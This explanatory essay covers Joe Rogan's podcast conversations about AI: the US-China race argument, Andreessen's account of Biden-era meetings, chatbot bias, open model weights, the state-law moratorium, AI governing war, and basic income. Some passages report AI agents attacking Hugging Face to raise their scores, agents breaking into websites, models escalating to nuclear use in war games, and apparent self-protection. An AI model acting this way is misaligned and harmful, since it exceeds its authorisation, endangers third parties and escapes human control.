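The usual answer to Carlson's question about the data centres is that someone else would build the technology anyway. Rogan tends to raise this arms-race argument as a question or a comparison. In December 2025 he asked Huang whether beating China and other adversaries to advanced AI could be critical for national security. Two months later he told Hafer, "It's a Manhattan project for super intelligent AI", referring to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

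The argument depends on four claims: that China would keep going if America slowed down, that getting there first brings a decisive advantage, that the winner would control what it had built, and that no agreement could hold both countries back.

Some evidence suggests that China would keep developing AI if America slowed down. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Beijing answered that September's American appeals with a three-sentence statement. But dismissing appeals from foreign billionaires is different from refusing a treaty with inspections, and China has accepted some limits before. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, who used to run the electronics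 company HTC's business in China, calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". He is too confident, since nobody has tested whether it would.

The Manhattan Project is a warning that a race can continue after the original reason for it has gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The parallel is limited, because China is a far more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in atomic weapons.

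Huang told Rogan that nobody really knows what AI will mean for geopolitics, but that new technology has always created superpowers. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies had been inside the project. A self-improving AI might widen its owner's lead in a way that a bomb could not. That would increase both the advantage of coming first and the danger of losing control.

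The argument is weakest on control. Roman Yampolskiy had told Rogan that it makes no difference who builds a system nobody can control. According to StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, Tristan Harris made a similar point on another podcast, saying, "In the race between the US and China, AI will win". He thinks countries should compete over who governs the technology best, since power is no use to a society that cannot control it.

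If losing control of superintelligence is far worse than losing the race to build it, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose, using invented scores, that a country gets 10 for building it first and keeping control, 5 if both countries hold back, minus 5 if its rival wins, and minus 100 if anyone loses control. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when the chance of losing control is below about 4.5 percent. Musk told Rogan the chance of a bad outcome was 20 percent. If the rival races regardless, with even odds of winning, joining in is better unless it adds much to the danger. If the risk is 20 percent when only the rival races, joining in becomes the worse choice once it raises the risk above about 26 percent.

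That makes an agreement very valuable if the two countries can check that it is working. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, stress that his plan for a joint American and Chinese slowdown is a proposal and not a prediction. The plan may well fail, but people who make the arms-race argument can also help bring about the hostility they assume. Patel, summarising Kokotajlo's November 2026 debate with Ege Erdil, writes that America should stop antagonising China if it will later need a treaty.

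In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. West reports that OpenAI then slowed its operations and that Anthropic, xAI and Google did the same, but a celebrity-news site is weak evidence for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Such a short wait would barely reduce any lead America has, so a person can accept much of the arms-race argument and still want to slow down.

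### Merging, consciousness, companions and aliens

To become the butterfly, people would need some way of joining the machine. Musk's company Neuralink puts electrodes in the brain so that a person can control a computer by thought, and in 2018 Musk told Rogan that those who can't beat AI should join it. Rogan was still discussing brain-computer interfaces in July 2025 with the podcaster Danny Jones, according to Shortform's *#2349*. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, has used his implant to move a cursor and play games. That matters enormously to him, but it is a long way from merging with a superintelligence. Even with a faster connection, the human might have little control if the AI had its own aims and did most of the thinking.

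Rogan told Lazar that some engineers already believe Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is sentient and lacks only a body. A few researchers do take the possibility seriously. Kyle Fish, who studies the welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was about a 15 percent chance that Claude or another current AI was conscious. Giving it a 15 percent chance is much weaker than believing it, and it is unclear why a body should be the only thing missing.

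In the same conversation, Rogan said that AI chooses a nuclear response in about 98 percent of simulated war games. He was probably thinking of an early 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which language models played the leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were much rarer.

Rogan's fear of AI companions comes largely from the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot makes a young programmer fall in love with her so that he will help her escape. In early 2023 he told the computer scientist and podcaster Lex Fridman (no. 1934) that it was one of his ten favourite films. In Swell AI's *Transcript for #1934*, he describes the scene where the robot comes back in clothes and a wig. He found it creepy and said that ChatGPT was doing the same thing. People can become attached to software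 that, like ChatGPT, has no plan to escape. In February 2023, users of the companion app Replika described something like grief after its maker removed erotic role-play from their chatbots.

Rogan has imagined how aliens might see humanity and its development of AI. In December 2024, he and the comedian Duncan Trussell discussed the drones people were reporting over New Jersey. According to Speak AI's *#2247*, Rogan speculated that the drones were "intergalactic beings" watching human hypocrisy. Federal agencies said the sightings were mostly ordinary drones, aircraft and stars. With Masters, he imagined an observer who recognises humanity as one more species building its replacement.

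The idea that advanced aliens would be artificial is respectable speculation. The astronomer Martin Rees has argued that machines would outlast the biological species that made them. The idea also raises a problem for the successor view, because if intelligent life usually turns into something godlike, there should be some trace of it in the sky, and astronomers haven't found any.

### How his views have changed

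Comparing Rogan's remarks over the years requires care. The show has more than 2,500 numbered episodes, which at two and a half hours each is over 6,000 hours of talk, and news sites pick out the most startling minutes. Rogan also adapts to his guests, sounding gloomier with Kokotajlo than with Huang, who told him that an AI doomsday would never happen. A random sample of everything he has said about AI would be better evidence of his views than a dozen famous clips.

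With that caution in mind, his basic idea has changed very little. In September 2018 he told Musk that people's appetite for the latest thing was driving the technology forward, and that he couldn't see them slowing it down. He made the same argument to Masters when he talked about materialism, but added that the end result would be a god.

ChatGPT made advanced AI feel closer to Rogan. He opened the Fridman episode by demanding to know what "your wacky coders" had done, and said that ChatGPT scared him. Fridman explained that OpenAI had trained a very large network on text and computer code, and then used people's rankings of its answers to improve it. He admitted that researchers didn't fully understand why this worked so well, which alarmed Rogan, who thought that was "too close to human thinking". Rogan compared ChatGPT to the message from space in the film *Contact*, seeing it as the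 first signal from a real artificial intelligence.

His tone has varied since then. NetFM (2025) presented his conversation with Jesse Michels that June as being about ominous signs that AI was already taking over. But that December he told Huang, "I don't assume that it would do harm to us", and said his fear was that humans would lose their place at the top, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never*. He was gloomier by February 2026, saying "We're obsolete" when Hafer pressed him on how things might turn out.

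He also gave Hafer a reason to expect harm. A program designed to eliminate the world's problems, he said, might trace most of them to humans, so it could carry out its instructions and still be a disaster. He compared the moment to the first reports of a virus in China, an analogy he took from an essay by Matt Shumer. Shumer runs an AI company, though Calfkicker describes him as leaving one.

Rogan told Sam Morril in September 2026 that "we're in trouble", and he still described the situation in terms of a film, calling it *The Terminator* "on steroids". But AI agents had by then broken into real websites, and he feared they would take over the power grid next, which is a more practical worry than a digital god. In December 2015 human hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, and an AI agent could do similar damage without being conscious, godlike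 or a successor to humanity.

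## Whom does Rogan trust to control AI, and what has he said about laws and jobs?

Rogan trusts almost nobody with AI. Guests have given him reasons to distrust the government, and he is wary of the few people who might own the technology. In September 2026 he wondered aloud whether AI might govern better than either.

### Andreessen's case against government control

In episode 2234, on 26 November 2024, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI start-ups, told Rogan that White House meetings that spring were the most alarming he had ever attended. He said officials had described a future in which the government would completely control a small number of large AI companies. "They said don't even start startups," he recalled, because the government would not let them succeed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House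 meeting last spring*, a sympathetic opinion column, Rogan gasped and asked what a person does after a meeting like that. Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

Andreessen has told this story in several places, and people often mix up the versions. In July 2024, four months before the Rogan episode, he warned that President Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had said "don't fund AI startups", according to TechCrunch (2024). In the same interview, published by The Free Press, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, revived the Weiss clip in March 2026. According to the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026), he wrote in a post with nearly 60 million views that Andreessen's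 account was true and that Biden's AI staff had since gone to work for Anthropic. Their later jobs are poor evidence of what anyone told Andreessen in 2024.

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes his firm's founders naming some of the officials they met: Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. But the founders did not say who made the remarks about start-ups, and TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew how the other people in the room would recall the conversation. Sam Altman, who had his own meetings with the administration, denied hearing any plan to limit AI to a few companies, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Altman isn't a neutral witness either, because he ran one of the companies that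 such a plan would have favoured.

The officials' best answer is their public record, which was much milder than the plan Andreessen described. Biden's order of October 2023 made companies report training runs above a very high threshold of computing power, which no publicly known model had then reached. It did not require a licence, and it told agencies to promote competition. In July 2024 an agency in Raimondo's department advised against restricting models whose weights anyone can download, the kind small companies rely on most. None of this proves that Andreessen made the story up. An official may have predicted that only two or three companies could afford the most advanced training, and Andreessen may have heard the prediction as a plan. Or an official may have said exactly what he reported and then lost the argument inside the government.

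Andreessen also had money at stake. His firm had invested in the AI companies xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, and rules that favoured the largest laboratories could have greatly reduced the value of such investments. He had complained to Rogan about a few insiders deciding the future of AI, but by 2026 he was one of them. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that his firm by then managed $90 billion and had become a key adviser to White House officials on AI.

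He also told Rogan that banks had closed the accounts of about 30 technology founders in four years, under pressure from the government and with no right of appeal. Letters that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase obtained through a lawsuit partly support this. They show that a federal regulator had asked banks to pause some of their cryptocurrency business, but they don't show that officials were punishing AI founders or political enemies.

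Rogan barely tested Andreessen's claims. Even the Washington Examiner columnist, who believed Andreessen, conceded that Rogan asked very few follow-up questions. It would have helped a great deal to ask who made the remarks Andreessen described and whether anyone else in the room wrote them down.

### What Andreessen added in 2026

When Andreessen returned on 19 May 2026 (no. 2501), his side had been in power for more than a year. In Shortform's summary of the episode, *#2501* (2026), he praises Flock, a network of cameras that uses AI to identify number plates. He said it had helped police catch teenage shooting suspects after they drove out of Austin, which had switched it off over privacy concerns. He and Rogan accepted that a corrupt official could use such a system for personal revenge, and Andreessen wanted legal safeguards and penalties for misuse.

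That sounds odd from someone so alarmed by government control, but it fits his earlier argument to the Biden administration that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. That approach works well when a policeman uses a camera network to stalk a former girlfriend, but badly for loss of control, where there may be no misuse to punish and the harm may be too large to repair.

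Andreessen told Rogan that AI models have no drives or survival instinct, and that when one seems to protect itself, it is replaying a story from its training data, often one written by the pessimists themselves. He may be right about some of the laboratory cases, but this is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because a system acting out a story about an escape can still break into a real computer. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer were trying to raise their scores, which they could do without a survival instinct or a story to act out.

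The Trump administration has since moved some way towards the kind of oversight Andreessen opposed. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported that in August 2026 it invited the main AI companies to review a framework under which they would voluntarily give the government their models before release. Biden's officials had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic two years earlier. Techdirt takes the harshest view, that the investors who backed Trump wanted access and power all along. A kinder explanation is that governments of either party become nervous once AI systems are capable enough.

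### Political bias in chatbots

Andreessen also told Rogan that people will soon deal with doctors, courts, schools and officials through AI, so the values its makers build into it will affect everyone. He said that Chinese models have to follow the Communist Party's line and that American ones reflect the biases of their programmers.

Rogan has made similar complaints about chatbots. Google gave critics like him an obvious example in February 2024, when its Gemini model, asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, produced some who were Black or Asian. Google apologised and stopped the model from generating images of people for several months.

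There is evidence of a more general lean. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 24 language models 11 political questionnaires and found in 2024 that most answered to the left of centre. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed the same year that such answers are unstable, because a model often gives a different opinion when it has to pick from a list than when it can answer in its own words. So Rogan is probably right that a lean exists, but a questionnaire is a poor measure of what users see.

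Many of Rogan's guests would prefer a chatbot from an owner they like, but that would still let a few people change what millions of users read without asking anyone. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok to make it less "politically correct". Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company had to apologise.

### Zuckerberg on engineers and open models

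Mark Zuckerberg came on the show in January 2025 (no. 2255), days after Meta, where Andreessen was then a board member, had ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. He told Rogan that Biden officials had shouted and sworn at his staff to get posts about COVID-19 vaccines taken down. This was close to what Rogan already believed about censorship, and he listened sympathetically. Six months before the interview, the Supreme Court had dismissed a case about such pressure because the people suing could not show that the government had caused their injuries. The court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

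Zuckerberg predicted that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI system in 2025 that could do the work of a mid-level software engineer. He was slightly early. In the first half of that year, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and found that AI tools made them 19 percent slower, although they thought they had been faster. By May 2026, Andreessen was telling Rogan that programmers with AI assistants were up to 20 times more productive and often supervised 20 or more agents at once. Andreessen is an investor and his figure is not a measurement, and supervising 20 agents is different from finishing 20 people's work. Still, AI is clearly moving in the direction Zuckerberg predicted.

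His other claim has held up less well. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, and Zuckerberg presented this as protection against any one company controlling AI. The argument is good as far as it goes, because no company or official can take away a capable model that people run on their own machines, or change its answers overnight. But if published weights turn out to be dangerous, nobody can recall them.

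Publishing models is a weak check on Meta's power because the company can stop whenever it likes, and Zuckerberg has always reserved that option. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if they became capable enough to make publication irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and in April 2026 it launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights.

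### The state-law moratorium

In June 2025, during about 12 minutes on AI near the start of episode 2331, Rogan was astonished and appalled to learn that Congress might stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. He opposed the proposal, which many of his technology guests wanted.

The proposal was a short passage in Trump's long budget bill, which the House of Representatives had passed in May by a single vote. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, while leaving ordinary criminal and general consumer laws in place. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the passage and would have voted no if she had.

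Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would impose heavy legal costs on small companies and help China in the race to build AI. The first point is serious, since a start-up can't afford Google's lawyers. But Congress had no national law ready to replace the state laws, so there might have been very few rules for ten years. One law at risk was Tennessee's, which protects people against AI imitations of their voices. It is meant for people like Rogan, whose cloned voice had advertised a libido pill.

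The Senate tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then worked out a five-year version with exceptions, but Blackburn abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Within months, Republican leaders tried and failed to put a similar measure into that year's defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. The order couldn't repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of those laws.

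Rogan doesn't seem to have connected the moratorium with Andreessen, who had won his sympathy seven months earlier and whose firm wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Someone could consistently oppose both a federal takeover of AI and a ban on state rules if they wanted many governments to have a little power over the technology and none to have very much. Rogan has not stated that view, and he seems to react against whichever group is about to get its way.

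### The "digital god" and the "crazy hope"

In July 2026 he objected that a "select few group of people" could end up controlling a "digital god". This adds a political question to his older idea of a digital successor as a step in evolution. If the successor has owners, people can reasonably ask who chose them.

The "crazy hope" Rogan described to Rovelli two months later extended to foreign policy. Scribner reports that he imagined people eventually handing over to AI even "how we interact with other countries". He knew the idea would terrify people, but asked them to consider how badly humans had done so far, and to imagine every international conflict ending the moment AI took charge of weapons and the use of force. He said this even though the thought of an AI takeover horrified him.

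Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for more human control over AI, rejected the idea. She said AI systems have no soul or conscience and "no accountability to the American people", and that decisions about war must stay in human hands. Her point about souls is weaker, since an autopilot has no conscience and people trust it with their lives. Her point about accountability is much harder to answer. Voters can remove a president who starts a foolish war, and a court can try a general who commits a crime, but nobody can punish a computer program in any way that matters. The people who installed it could also blame it for their own decisions. Rogan would presumably reply that voters rarely manage to punish anyone for wars as it is.

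His hope also assumes that wars happen because leaders are foolish or wicked. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is so destructive that there is nearly always some deal both sides would prefer to fighting, but they fail to reach it because each has reasons to bluff about its strength and neither can trust the other to keep its word. AI might reduce bluffing if both sides let the same system inspect their forces and trusted it to keep their secrets. But it could make their promises binding only if it could enforce them, and a system that could enforce peace on America and China would be more powerful than either. Rogan also told Lazar, with some exaggeration, that AI nearly always uses nuclear weapons in war games, which would be a reason not to rely on it to keep the peace.

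Distrust probably explains most of Rogan's hope for an AI ruler. If officials lie and companies are greedy, a ruler with no career to protect and no shares to sell is appealing. But people would still have to build it, decide what it should aim for and keep the computers running. If they could correct it or switch it off, they would be the select few whom Rogan fears, and if nobody could, his guests' warnings about loss of control would apply in full. The way to avoid both problems is to share control widely, through inspections, courts and elections, or through a treaty of the kind Kokotajlo wants. That requires working governments, but Rogan's hope starts from the belief that governments don't work.

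### Jobs and basic income

Andrew Yang raised the subject of work on the show in February 2019 (no. 1245). He argued that automation had already destroyed about four million manufacturing jobs, mostly in the Midwestern states that elected Trump, and would next replace lorry drivers, shop assistants and call-centre staff. Retraining programmes, he said, had mostly failed such workers. He proposed a basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult, funded largely by a new sales tax. Rogan was receptive and has since said he supports the idea.

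Yang overstated the role of machines, because competition from Chinese imports also closed many of those factories. He also got the order wrong, since there are still millions of lorry drivers and the first signs of trouble are among young office workers. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to it.

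In May 2026 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya (no. 2494) told Rogan that a Californian who earns a million dollars in wages pays about half of it in tax, while someone who makes the same sum from investments pays half as much. He argued that AI will widen the gap by letting owners make more with fewer workers. In the transcript from StationLM, he proposes taxing companies more heavily than people, with a discount for companies that do some public good, as Andrew Carnegie did with libraries. His figures somewhat overstate the gap, because California taxes investment gains at the same rate as wages, but it is still large, with the investor's bill nearer two-thirds of the worker's.

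One of the two men, probably Rogan, then asked where the money would go and who would manage it. Yang's plan partly resolves this, since officials have little to manage when everyone gets the same cheque. But people with no wages would depend on that cheque completely, and whoever could cut it would have great power over them.

Rogan's deeper worry is that people would feel lost without work, even if they had enough money. He raised it in 2025 with Josh Waitzkin, a former chess prodigy who took up martial arts. Sociologists saw something like this in the early 1930s in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The men had all day free, yet they borrowed fewer library books than before and walked more slowly down the street. They were also very poor, so it's unclear what would have happened if they'd had a basic income.

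A more recent experiment comes closer. From 2020, researchers with funding from Altman and others gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month, Yang's figure, for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. The first group worked about an hour and a quarter less each week than the second and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't become idle, but jobs were still available to them and their neighbours still worked.

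Chess, Waitzkin's old game, offers some comfort. Far more people play it online now than in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion, but hardly any of them ever had to make a living from it.
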